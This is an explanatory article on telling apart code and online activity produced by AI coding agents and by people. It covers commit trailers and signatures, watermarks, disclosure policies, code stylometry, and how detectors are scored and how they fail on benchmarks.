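# Forensic attribution of software and online activity to AI agents or humans

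## The questions an investigator has to separate

Forensic attribution means finding out who or what wrote a piece of software, ran an online account or carried out an intrusion. For most of its history, the candidates were people and the simple programs they wrote, but they now include AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file editor and a command line, that it uses to carry out a task over many steps with little or no human input. Agents write code for public projects and post on social platforms, often through accounts that look like anyone else's, so more people now have to judge whether they are dealing with an agent or a person.

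A dispute over code submitted to Open-tv, a small internet television player now called Fred TV, shows why attribution is hard. One unpaid developer writes and maintains the player. A contributor sent in a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The developer closed it with a comment that it was likely AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the comment. The contributor said AI tools had supplied only autocompletion, the suggestions that appear in an editor while a person types. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to illustrate a gap in the evidence. The changes carried no signature, or explicit mark of agent authorship, and nothing else on the public record settles which account is right. The endorsements add little, because they reflect only how the change looked to readers.

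### From task to pull request

A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and their history. Each recorded set of changes is a commit, with a short message in which the author describes the change. A pull request bundles one or more commits and goes to the project's maintainers, who can accept or refuse it. Each pull request comes from an account, the registered identity that a person or program uses on a site such as GitHub.

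Autocompletion suggests a few words or lines at a time, and the person at the keyboard accepts or ignores each suggestion. A coding agent does much more of the work. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) counts tools as agents if they edit code across a whole repository, run tests and submit pull requests from instructions in plain language.

GitHub's own agent, Copilot, is the easiest to watch because GitHub publishes its session logs. A developer assigns Copilot an issue, which describes a bug or a wanted feature. Copilot opens a pull request and posts a plan with a checklist. It then works in rounds. In each round, it briefly states what it will do next, takes one or more actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and uses the results in the next round. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,581 of these pull requests. The median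 first run took 35 rounds and about 15 minutes. In one example, Copilot worked for 17 minutes, then for another ten after the developer commented to ask for an addition. A batch of review comments started a third run of about the same length. The developer merged the result a little over six hours after the pull request opened.

With a log like that, an investigator can attribute the activity mostly by reading. Most coding agents leave no public log, though, and Ghaleb points out that developers also run agents on their own machines and submit the work under their own accounts. Maintainers, like open-tv's, then receive only the changed files, the messages and an account name. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) observe that reviewers rarely know how each line was produced and infer it from cues such as the description, the tests and the way a contributor answers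 questions.

### Four questions inside one accusation

"Was this AI?" runs together four questions that need different evidence:

- Content: did a model generate the text or code?
- Autonomy: did an agent act without step-by-step direction from a person?
- Identity: which model or agent was it?
- Operator: which person or organisation set the agent up and runs it?

The two sides of the open-tv dispute disagree about how much the machine wrote and who was directing it. The contributor had already conceded using autocompletion, which today is usually the output of a language model too, so proof that a model generated part of the 8,770 lines would fit both accounts. Even proof that a model generated all of them would not show that an agent was at work, because a person can accept thousands of suggestions one at a time or copy whole files out of a chatbot. Evidence of who was directing the machine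 would be in a session log or a record of edits in the order they happened, and a finished pull request contains neither.

If a log showed that an agent made the whole change alone, that would settle the question of autonomy, but it might not identify the agent. Many agent products resemble one another, and some let the user choose among models from several companies, so the agent's name does not identify the model. Identifying the agent also reveals little about who operated it. If it was Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, any customer who uses it could be the operator. Finding the operator does not show that they authorised what the agent did.

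The answers can also come in a different order. At open-tv, an account holder could be held accountable for the change from the start, but it is still unknown how the code was written. In an intrusion, investigators can have clear traces of an agent but no idea who runs it.

### Mixed cases

Each of the four questions would be easier to answer if people and agents worked separately. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do, using almost 18,000 working sessions that developers had agreed to log, with a record of whether the person or the agent wrote each committed line. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, and in 34% both contributed. In the remaining 25% the person wrote every committed line and used the agent to explain code, look for bugs or run version-control commands. These shares may not hold for developers in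 general, because volunteers for a logging tool are early adopters. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code also more than doubled in eight months. An agent that handles version control can record a commit in which a person wrote everything, so even certain evidence that an agent was present does not prove that it wrote the code.

Maintainers probably most often suspect that a person has pasted in model output. In setting out what the Open Transit Software Foundation expects of contributors, Brethorst (2025) complains about people who paste an issue into ChatGPT and submit whatever comes back. In such cases a model generated the content, but no agent acted. The code alone gives an investigator little basis for distinguishing this from an agent's work, because the same model may have produced both.

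Some people steer an agent as it works. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Sohail and colleagues found at least one such intervention in 42% of Copilot's pull requests, with a median of two. In the most extreme case in the sample they read closely, the developer gave up after nine rounds of correction, closed the pull request and assigned the same issue to Copilot again. The new attempt took six more rounds before it was good enough to merge. Whether an agent acted "without step-by-step direction" is a matter of degree in such cases, so a finding is more useful if it separates what the person decided from what was left to the agent.

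People sometimes edit an agent's work afterwards. Among the merged Copilot pull requests in which nobody had asked the agent for further work, 38% also contained commits by the developer. In one case that Sohail and colleagues describe, the developer abandoned Copilot's pull request and opened a new one containing all of Copilot's commits and one more. Anyone who relied on the submitting account would credit a person with all of it. An attribution that is right for a pull request may therefore be wrong for one of its commits, or for some of the lines in a commit.

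A person can also pose as an agent. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents whose entry puzzle is supposed to admit only agents. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that people can solve the puzzle by hand or with a language model and then post through agent accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traces the network's most striking theme, the apparent awakening of AI consciousness, to accounts with clear signs of human involvement. That conclusion rests largely on the timing of posts, which is indirect evidence. Even the genuine agents on Moltbook are hard to classify, because their operators write configuration files that set their personality, beliefs and rules for posting. 10a Labs calls the result "delegated agency". An agent can therefore generate and publish a post with nobody watching and still be following a person's script.

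### How to read a detector's score

When logs and signatures are missing, investigators often use a detector, a program that scores how agent-like each commit or account seems. They pick a threshold, and the detector flags everything that scores above it. The measures of how well a detector works are easy to confuse, so here is an invented example with 1,000 commits.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
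|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-made | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Human-made | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all commits that are agent-made (here 50 of 1,000, or 5%). Recall is the share of agent-made commits that the detector flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of human-made commits that it flags (95 of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged commits that are agent-made (40 of 135, or about 30%).

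So a detector that catches four-fifths of the agents and wrongly flags only a tenth of the people is wrong about seven in ten of the commits it flags. The human-made commits are so numerous that a small fraction of them outnumbers the agents. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

If half of the 1,000 commits were agent-made, the same detector would flag 400 of them and 50 human ones, and precision would rise to 89%. Many published tests use balanced samples like this, and the precision they report would be lower in a repository where agents are rare. Accuracy can also mislead, because on the commits in the table the detector gets 895 right, fewer than the 950 it would get right by never flagging anything.

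ROC AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random agent-made commit above a random human-made one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It normally depends on the full range of scores, which the table leaves out, but we can calculate it by assuming that the detector gives only a flag and that a coin toss settles ties. The agent's commit then scores higher when it is flagged and the human's is not, which has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The two tie when both or neither are flagged, which has probability 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, and the coin toss ranks the agent's commit higher in half of those ties. The AUC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. This calculation doesn't use the base rate, so a detector can have a high AUC and still have poor precision.

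The invented figures are close to real ones. The best detector that Horikawa and colleagues ran on their full test set of 2.7 million commits reached an AUC of 0.859 and a precision of 0.332. Agents made 5.9% of those commits. Counting a detector's errors requires knowing who made each commit, but their data labels a commit "human" if it had no recognised mark of AI assistance and did not come from a known bot. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be commits by agents that left no mark. Most other figures of this kind have the same limitation.

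A precision of one in three is also an average over all flagged commits. An investigator judging a particular commit starts from that figure and revises it as other evidence comes in.

### Who needs an answer, and what a mistake costs

Maintainers make these judgements most often, and usually quickly. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", a term for low-value generated work. Half of those closed without a merge were closed within about six hours. For 117 pull requests, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated, and for 439 the maintainer gave no reason. Only 13.9% of the contributors had disclosed AI use at the outset.

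Raskin and colleagues accept that some of these flags may have caught inexperienced people, but they are somewhat reassured that only 4.1% of authors protested. The low rate is weak reassurance, because a newcomer may leave instead of protesting. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 30% of contributors with rejected pull requests said the experience had discouraged them.

 A low rate of protest is thin evidence that the flags were right, because people who feel wrongly accused can walk away without arguing.

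Suspicion of AI use also leads reviewers to demand more of work they don't reject outright. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners about a change that claims to tidy code without altering its behaviour and has passed the automatic checks. 52% would probably accept the change without further explanation if a human wrote it, compared with 20% if it was AI-generated, though the wording and order of the questions may have widened the gap. A careful newcomer whose code is wrongly labelled as AI-generated therefore faces extra scrutiny.

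Failing to spot AI-generated code also does harm. It takes up reviewing time, and in the forum thread *AI generated content in the Godot Game Engine codebase*, a maintainer of the engine fears accepting code that turns out not to be copyrightable and having to deal with the legal consequences. Brethorst avoids the problem by reserving the right to close anything that looks generated, without debating whether it was. This is a defensible way to ration reviewers' time and requires no finding about authorship, but it becomes unfair when others treat a closure as a finding that AI wrote the submission.

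Attribution mistakes in research are harder to see and spread further. Ghaleb found that at least 5% of the pull requests labelled human in a widely used dataset contained text disclosing an agent's help. Every comparison of agents with people that relies on such labels treats some agent-assisted work as human, and counts of agent activity are too low.

Incident responders, who investigate and contain intrusions, lose time when they get the attribution wrong. If they mistake an agent for a person, they may underestimate how many systems it can work on at once. If they mistake a person for an agent, they may look for records from a provider, the company that serves the model, when none exist. Social platforms mostly need to know whether activity is autonomous, and their errors either silence real people or leave automated campaigns running. On Moltbook, 10a Labs recorded bursts of about 5,000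 posts in one minute.

AI companies need to know both which model was used in an attack and who was operating it. If a company wrongly identifies the model as its own, it will search its logs for a customer who isn't in them, and may suspend an innocent one. If it wrongly rules its model out, the agent keeps its access to the model.

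## Checking signatures, accounts and other declared marks

An investigator should look for marks that an agent left openly before testing the style of a change or the timing of an account's activity. The check takes minutes and often needs only the public record. Most of the main coding agents sign their work by default, and some marks also include the names of the model and the person who gave it the task.

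### What the main agents leave by default

Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built around, stores two names with every commit: the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who recorded it. The commit message can end with trailers, which are lines in a fixed "name: value" format. Here is an invented commit made with Claude Code:

```
Author:    Dana Reyes <dana@example.org>
Committer: Dana Reyes <dana@example.org>

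Reject empty passwords at login

Check the length before hashing the password, and add
a test that submits an empty form.

Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
Claude-Session: (link to the session)
```

Dana Reyes is both author and committer because Claude Code works under the developer's account. The "Co-Authored-By" trailer names the model and gives an Anthropic address. The "Claude-Session" trailer links to the session but, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, appears only for sessions that run in the cloud or that the user controls remotely. When Claude Code opens a pull request, it also adds "Generated with Claude Code" to the description.

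Commits made by GitHub's Copilot cloud agent list Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as the co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). An "Agent-Logs-Url" trailer links each commit to the session log. The agent can push only to branches (separate lines of work in a repository) whose names begin with "copilot/", according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*.

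The table also includes four other agents: Cursor (which comes with a code editor of the same name), Cognition's Devin, Google's Jules and OpenAI's Codex. The account names are the ones Horikawa and colleagues searched for.

| Agent | Name on the commit | Other default marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The developer's | Trailer naming the model; notice in the pull request; link to some sessions |
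| Copilot's cloud agent | Copilot | Requester as co-author; link to the log; "copilot/" branch |
| Cursor on the user's computer | The developer's | "Made with Cursor" trailer |
| Cursor in the cloud | Cursor Agent (account cursoragent) | User as co-author |
| Devin | devin-ai-integration[bot] | Session link in the pull request |
| Jules | google-labs-jules[bot] | |
| Codex on the user's computer | The developer's | No trailer |

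Codex can add a co-author trailer, according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, but only if the user turns on a setting, which *Config basics* listed as experimental and off by default in May 2026. Pull requests can reveal more than commits. Ghaleb found the agent's name in the text of 83% of Codex's pull requests and 98% of Copilot's and Devin's.

The model named in a commit trailer may have written little of the code. Claude Code inserts the name of the model in use when it makes the commit, and the user may have switched models earlier in the session. It writes "Claude" alone when it can't confirm the version, and "Claude Code" when it can't match the model to any of Anthropic's. A "Claude Code" trailer doesn't prove that an Anthropic model was used, because it can also appear when a user connects the tool to another company's model.

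### How a research dataset turns marks into labels

Much research on coding agents relies on AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests labelled using these marks. Ghaleb describes a different rule for almost every agent. AIDev identifies Copilot and Devin by their bot accounts, Cursor mostly by the committer name "cursoragent", and Codex by its connection to GitHub. It can identify Claude Code only by the text it adds to pull requests. All 458 Claude Code pull requests in Ghaleb's sample have the co-author trailer because those without it would not have been included, so the sample doesn't show that users usually keep the trailer.

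Some of the missing cases are among the pull requests that AIDev labels human. Ghaleb searched 6,618 of these for co-author trailers naming a tool, "Generated with" lines, session links and similar text, and found that 334 (5%) disclosed an agent's help. The search ignored ordinary "Co-authored-by" and "Signed-off-by" trailers because people also use them to credit one another and to certify their own work. Counting those would have roughly tripled the estimate. An investigator should likewise search for an agent's name or address, not for the trailer alone.

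One agent's mark also doesn't rule out a second agent. Eleven of the Cursor pull requests carried a Claude Code trailer as well. Horikawa and colleagues, who built their own dataset of commits, set aside 243 that matched more than one agent. They left out Codex because they couldn't identify its commits with their rules, so any unsigned Codex commits in those repositories would count as human.

### Why a missing mark proves little

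Most of these marks depend on settings. A Claude Code user can replace the commit trailer with any text or hide all attribution with one setting. The user's written instructions to the agent about attribution also override the default lines, unless the user's organisation has fixed the lines centrally. The trailer that Cursor adds on a user's computer has an on-off switch, and Cursor's *Git* explains that an enterprise administrator can turn it off for a whole organisation. An unmarked commit may therefore reflect an employer's choice rather than an attempt by the developer to hide something.

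The default settings for these marks can also change between releases. Horikawa and colleagues note that Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, changed its default for adding Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. A developer who never opened the settings could have left different marks from one release to the next. To interpret a missing mark, an investigator needs to know which version of the tool the developer was using.

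Attribution is harder to turn off for agents that run in the cloud. In *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user had turned attribution off but still found commits in the agent's name. Cursor replied that the setting covers only the agent on the user's computer. Its cloud agents always commit under their own identity, and users could not yet change that. As workarounds, Cursor suggested using a script to strip the agent's line from each commit message, or squashing or amending the commits to change the author. Squashing combines several commits into one, and many projects routinely do it when accepting a pull request, so a mark can be lost even when nobody meant to hide it.

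The weight of a missing mark depends on which agent the investigator suspects. Copilot's cloud agent always commits under its own name, so a missing mark is some evidence that it didn't make the change, if the original commits are available. For Codex, a missing mark is almost no evidence. When no marks remain, the investigator has to rely on the style and size of the change, which are much weaker evidence.

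### Why a mark can be false

Git doesn't check the names recorded in a commit. GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* points out that a person working on their own computer can set both the author and the committer. Anyone can also type a trailer, since it is ordinary text in the commit message.

*Copilot commit signing* (2025) shows how easy it is to imitate an agent's commits. After using Copilot's agent in a repository, the developer who wrote the post copied the committer details from the agent's work into a new commit, which then looked like Copilot's. The post points to the missing "Verified" badge, which GitHub shows when a cryptographic signature is valid, as the flaw in the fake. But Copilot's agent couldn't sign commits at the time, so its real commits would have lacked the badge too.

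A false mark can also appear without intent to deceive. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reports that Visual Studio Code credited Copilot for work done by a human developer. Dmitriy Vasyura of Microsoft accepted that the editor should not add the credit when the user has disabled AI features, or report changes that AI didn't make. He promised to turn the default off again in version 1.119. Commits from the affected releases may name Copilot as co-author even though no AI was involved. AI work can also carry a person's name. OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex uses "Jane Doe" as its example of a custom co-author.

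Most contributors have little to gain by posing as an agent, so a trailer naming an agent on an ordinary commit is good evidence that the agent took part. A trailer on a malicious change is much weaker evidence, because the person responsible may want to shift the blame. Even a genuine trailer doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote.

### What a cryptographic signature proves

A commit's cryptographic signature is a code that the signer's software computes with a secret key from the commit's contents, including its files, message and names. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the code and that nobody has altered the commit since.

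GitHub announced in April 2026 that Copilot's cloud agent now signs every commit it makes (*Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*). GitHub verifies a bot's signature only if the request comes from the authenticated bot and contains no custom author or committer details (*About commit signature verification*). Copying Copilot's name is therefore no longer enough to fake one of its commits convincingly.

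An unsigned commit in Copilot's name from after that date needs explaining, but the cause may be innocent. If a maintainer accepts a pull request with GitHub's "Rebase and merge" option, GitHub creates modified copies of the commits without verification. The investigator should check the original commits in the pull request before treating the missing badge as a sign of forgery.

A signature from a person's key shows less about how the code was made. GitLab, another code-hosting service, notes that signing verifies only the committer's identity, and the author may be someone else. If a developer has set Git to sign automatically, an agent on the same computer can also produce commits with the developer's valid signature. The badge then shows whose key signed the commit, but not whether a person or an agent made the change.

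A "Verified" badge also remains after the owner revokes the key. GitHub checks a signature once and stores the result permanently, so a commit made with a stolen key can keep its badge after the owner discovers the theft. The stored record includes the time of the check, which is useful because GitHub sets it, whereas the dates inside a commit come from the computer that made it and can be changed by the user.

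### Disclosure rules in open-source projects

Some projects ask contributors to declare AI use. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, for example, asks them to disclose an AI's help in an "Assisted-by" trailer. An agent must not add the separate "Signed-off-by" trailer, because only a person can legally certify that the contribution meets the project's terms. That person must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

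The kernel's developers have disagreed about how much that trailer should contain. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, objected that naming the model gives companies free advertising and adds little useful information. The old format in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* included the agent and the model version, and the July patch shortens it to "Assisted-by: LLM". Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, signed off on the patch. Reviewers can still see from the shorter trailer that a language model helped, but an investigator would have to find out which one another way.

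These rules depend on contributors telling the truth. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the policy arrived with Linux 7.0, and that the developer Sasha Levin had promised to write it without committing to enforce it. According to another patch, *[PATCH] docs*, leaving out the trailer may impede acceptance. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that projects automatically check each incoming change for a disclosure trailer. Such a check can catch a forgotten trailer but not a false one.

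Other projects ban AI contributions outright. Gentoo, a version of Linux, forbids any content "created with the assistance of" AI language tools, as quoted by It's FOSS. Read literally, that would cover the autocompletion that the open-tv contributor admitted to using. The programming language Zig also has a strict ban. Willison (2026) says the developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, changed their own copy of Zig and didn't plan to submit the work, citing the ban. One of Zig's core contributors replied that the project would have refused that change anyway for technical reasons.

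Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation starts the case for the project's ban on AI-assisted contributions with the fact that successful projects receive more pull requests than they can process. A ban may well save reviewing time, but it probably makes attribution harder. AI users who respect it stay away, and those who ignore it have a strong reason to remove every mark of AI use.

### Marks that don't rely on the contributor's word

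Horikawa and colleagues recommend that the makers of coding agents record attribution when a commit is made, in signed data that survives later edits and squashing. Copilot already signs its commits, and because it runs on GitHub's servers, the user never holds the key. For an agent that runs on a developer's own computer, the provider would have to keep the key and sign remotely, because a user who controls the key can sign anything with it. Squashing also creates a new commit that the old signature doesn't cover, so the hosting site would have to carry the record over.

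Web agents can identify themselves in a similar way. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key, the agent signs each request it sends to a website, and the site checks the signature. This works only if both the company and the site take part. A valid signature shows which service sent the request, but not which customer gave the instruction. An agent that sends no signature looks like any other unsigned visitor, so the method is better at admitting agents that identify themselves than at detecting those that don't.

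An agent identifier could supply the missing information about which customer operates an agent. It is a number or certificate for one agent, linked to a record of the agent's model and operator. A provider or registry has to issue it and check the operator's details, and websites have to ask for it. The system fails if operators can register under false names, lend an identifier to another agent or run an agent without one.

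Watermarks differ from these marks because they are in the generated code itself. In one common design, the model uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, and leans towards the favoured half when it has a choice. Someone with the key can then count the favoured tokens. If a passage has *n* tokens and *f* of them are favoured, the score is

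z = (f − n/2) / √(n/4),

which is the number of standard deviations above what chance would produce. Suppose that a passage has 200 tokens, that the model has a real choice at 100 of them, and that it picks a favoured token in 80 of those cases. The other 100 split evenly, so *f* is 130 and *z* is about 4.2. Only about one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score that high.

A model often has less choice when writing code, because the rules of the language and the names already in use fix many of the tokens. If it has a choice at only 40 of the 200 tokens, the same preference gives an *f* of 112 and a *z* of about 1.7. About one unmarked passage in 22 would reach that score, which is too many to support an accusation. Watermarks therefore work better on long files than on small fixes. The provider has to add the watermark and give investigators a way to test for it. Renaming variables or having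 another model rewrite the code can remove it, and people who run an openly available model on their own machines can leave it out.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set this duty to begin on August 2, 2026. Article 50 doesn't mention source code, so it covers a coding agent's output only if code counts as text. It also exempts systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. This exemption might cover autocompletion but would be hard to apply to an agent that writes whole files. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, so it can suggest ways to comply but can't extend the duty to source code.

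## Testing source code for machine authorship

When a change carries no mark, an investigator can still examine the code itself. The main method is stylometry, which identifies an author from measurable habits of writing or coding. Researchers developed it to tell human programmers apart, and many detectors of machine-made code still rely on the same habits.

### How the method began with human programmers

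In 2015 Aylin Caliskan-Islam and colleagues published *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, a study of programs from Google Code Jam, a contest in which many people had each solved the same problems alone. Two solutions to the same problem differ mostly in their programmers' style, so a method that tells them apart can't be relying on what the programs do.

The study measured three kinds of coding habit. Layout features describe formatting, such as whether the author indents with tabs or spaces. Word-choice features count the keywords and names the author uses. Syntax features come from the abstract syntax tree, a diagram of the code's grammar. In the tree for `total = price * 2`, the top node is an assignment, which branches into the variable `total` and a multiplication. The multiplication then branches into `price` and `2`. Syntax features record how often each kind of node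 appears, how deep the tree is, and which kinds of node appear directly under which others. Renaming a variable or changing the indentation doesn't change the tree's shape, so these features are harder to change by accident.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues fed the measurements to a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than a tenth of the lines are blank, to predict the author. The trees are trained on different random samples of the programs and use different random subsets of the features, so they tend to make different errors. The forest picks the author predicted by the most trees. According to the paper's abstract, it picked the right author 98% of the time with 250 candidate programmers and 94% with 1,600. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) lists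 the larger test at 92%.

Ordinary software was much harder to attribute, because several people may work on one file and one person's share may be only a few lines. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to short fragments from shared repositories. With 104 candidates, the method identified the right programmer only about 50% to 60% of the time, though accuracy rose a lot when they pooled many fragments from the same account. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) mention a similar result for a later method based on syntax trees, which reached 98% accuracy on curated code but dropped sharply on realistic code.

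### Two versions of one function

Here are two invented Python functions that calculate an average. Both return zero for an empty list.

```python
def avg(xs):
  s=0
  for x in xs: s+=x
  return s/len(xs) if xs else 0
```

```python
def calculate_average(values: list[float]) -> float:
    """Return the average, or 0 if the list is empty."""
    # Handle the empty list
    if not values:
        return 0.0
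    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

Many reviewers would guess that a person wrote `avg` and a machine wrote `calculate_average`. The table lists features that a detector could measure, with a reason each might appear in the longer function even if a person wrote it.

| Feature | `avg` | `calculate_average` | Innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Two-space indents, no spaces around operators | Four-space indents, spaces around operators | A formatter, which is a program that lays out code automatically |
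| Comments and descriptions | None | 2 of 6 lines | An editor template, or a project rule that every function needs a description |
| Declared types | None | For the input and the result | A checking tool that rejects code without them |
| Mean length of a name | 1.75 characters | 11.5 characters | House style |
| Structure | A loop with a running total | An early exit, then the built-in `sum` | A habit from a textbook or an earlier code review |

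An investigator can rule out some of these explanations. Running the same formatter over both functions removes differences in layout, leaving only those in wording and structure. The function should also be compared with its neighbours, because a habit that everyone on the project shares is not evidence about this contributor. The most useful comparison is with the contributor's own older code, if there is any from before coding agents were common. Even a clear break in style could have causes other than an agent, such as a new employer or a new code editor.

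A short function can't safely be attributed to a person, since an agent may copy the terse style of the surrounding file or follow an instruction to disguise its work. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report two mistakes by their own detector that contradict the usual guess that terse code is human and commented code is machine-made. The detector flagged a person's two-line function as machine-made, apparently because it was concise and had no comments. It also classified a function by OpenAI's GPT-4 as human-written, although that function had a comment explaining what it did and another on its first step.

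### Three ways to build a detector

The most direct way to build a detector is to choose the features by hand. A program turns each piece of code into a list of numbers like those in the table. A training algorithm then uses many examples labelled "human" or "machine" to set a weight for each number. The detector scores new code by measuring the same features and combining them with these weights. Some detectors of this kind skip the syntax tree and use TF-IDF, which counts short sequences of words or characters and gives more weight to those that few programs contain. These detectors take little computation to train, and an investigator can see which features produced a score.

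A fine-tuned code model learns its own features. Developers start with a model such as CodeBERT, already trained on code in six programming languages. They add a final layer that outputs the probability that a piece of code is machine-made, then continue training on labelled examples. Many of these models accept only about 512 tokens. *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) handles longer programs by splitting them into overlapping chunks, scoring up to six of them and combining the scores. The drawback for forensic work is that a fine-tuned model gives a score without a reason. Other software can estimate which words affected the score, but such estimates are a poor substitute for a feature that an investigator can measure and explain to the person under suspicion.

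Probability methods use the fact that language models tend to choose tokens that they rate as probable. A detector runs a language model over the code and notes the probability the model gave to each token that actually comes next. Perplexity summarises how badly the model was surprised. If the *n* tokens had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, their product is 0.324 and the perplexity is 0.324^(−1/4), or about 1.33. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the perplexity is about 3.16, as if the model were choosing among about three equally likely tokens each time. Other things being equal, the passage with the lower perplexity is more likely to be machine-made.

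A more refined test makes small changes to the code and measures how they affect its probability. Machine-written text is usually close to a model's most probable wording, so most changes lower its probability. Human-written text is less sensitive to such changes. AIGCode Detector, for example, uses CodeBERT to rewrite parts of the code and combines the perplexity of the original with the variation among the rewritten versions. Probability methods need no labelled training examples, which is useful when new models appear every few months.

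Code's regular syntax weakens these methods, as Chauhan and Nur point out, just as it weakens watermarks. Suppose each four-token passage above also contains 12 brackets, colons and keywords with probabilities close to 1. The products hardly change, but *n* rises from 4 to 16, so the two perplexities fall to about 1.07 and 1.33. The passages still differ in the same choices, but the gap between their perplexities shrinks from 1.83 to 0.26, which ordinary variation between files can easily hide.

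Much of the code people write is predictable, partly because of syntax rules and partly because there are only a few sensible ways to open a file or sort a list. A careful programmer may well prefer the standard one. A person's textbook solution can therefore have very low perplexity, while a machine's code can have high perplexity if it uses a company's private library whose names were not in the measuring model's training data. The investigator also usually has to measure perplexity with a different model from the one that may have written the code.

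### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Most recent tests report a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for machine-made and human-made code. In the earlier example of 1,000 commits, the detector's F1 is 0.43 for the agent-made commits and 0.94 for the human-made ones, so its macro F1 is 0.69.

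The largest public test is a collection of about 2 million code samples in nine programming languages, with machine-made code from 77 models. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, built it to find out what happens when the code in a case differs from the code a detector was trained on. They trained detectors on 500,000 samples in Python, Java and C++, all of them solutions to algorithmic problems of the kind set in contests. They then tested the detectors on a million samples, some in other languages and some from research code and general-purpose software. These are the macro F1 scores, averaged over the detectors:

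| | Languages in the training data | New languages |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic problems | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Research code and general software | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Detectors did worse on code in an unfamiliar language, and much worse on an unfamiliar type of software. When the type of software was unfamiliar, they did no better in a language they knew. This is a problem for anyone investigating a real repository, because few repositories contain contest solutions. Results also varied widely between detectors, with an average of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.30.

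Random guessing would score 0.46 over the whole test, higher than any trained detector. The best trained detector, a simple one based on TF-IDF, scored 0.43, and CodeBERT scored 0.29. Fast-DetectGPT, a probability method that needs no training on labelled code, came closest to random guessing with 0.45.

A detector can do worse than guessing if it has learned a rule that no longer holds. The published scores imply that only about 22% of the test samples were machine-made, and a detector that called everything machine-made would score 0.18. Of the nine detectors with hand-chosen features, only the six that used syntax-tree features scored exactly 0.18. Those features had worked well on human contestants, but here they seem to have led the detectors to label every unfamiliar program machine-made. This is probably because, as Orel and colleagues point out, real software is structured differently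 from contest solutions, whoever writes it.

The fine-tuned models similarly gave too much weight to standard openings of contest programs, such as `#include` and `class Solution`. In unfamiliar code, explanatory words and comment marks often pushed them towards wrongly labelling human work as machine-written. This is a serious problem for research code, which often contains long comments by people who need to explain their methods.

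Most of the errors were also human code labeled as machine-made. All the detectors misclassified some of the same human-written samples, but no machine-made sample was misclassified by all of them. Orel and colleagues examined those human samples and found no consistent machine-like traits, such as repetitive patterns or wordy comments. The code was unlike the human code in the training data. A maintainer can't rule out this kind of false alarm by inspecting the code, because nothing in it explains the flag. Agreement between detectors is also weak evidence if they were all trained on the same narrow sample of human code.

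Orel and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model with no special training for the task, to reason about each piece of code and decide who wrote it. It scored 0.62 on a 5% sample of the test. That is higher than every trained detector, perhaps because a general model has seen many kinds of software, but still too low to support an accusation.

In 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of public competitions for language software, included a similarly designed task on detecting machine-made code. The training set again had 500,000 samples of algorithmic code, more than 90% of it in Python. The test set added five languages and other types of software. Most of the data came from an earlier collection that Orel and colleagues' benchmark is also based on, so the two tests aren't independent evidence.

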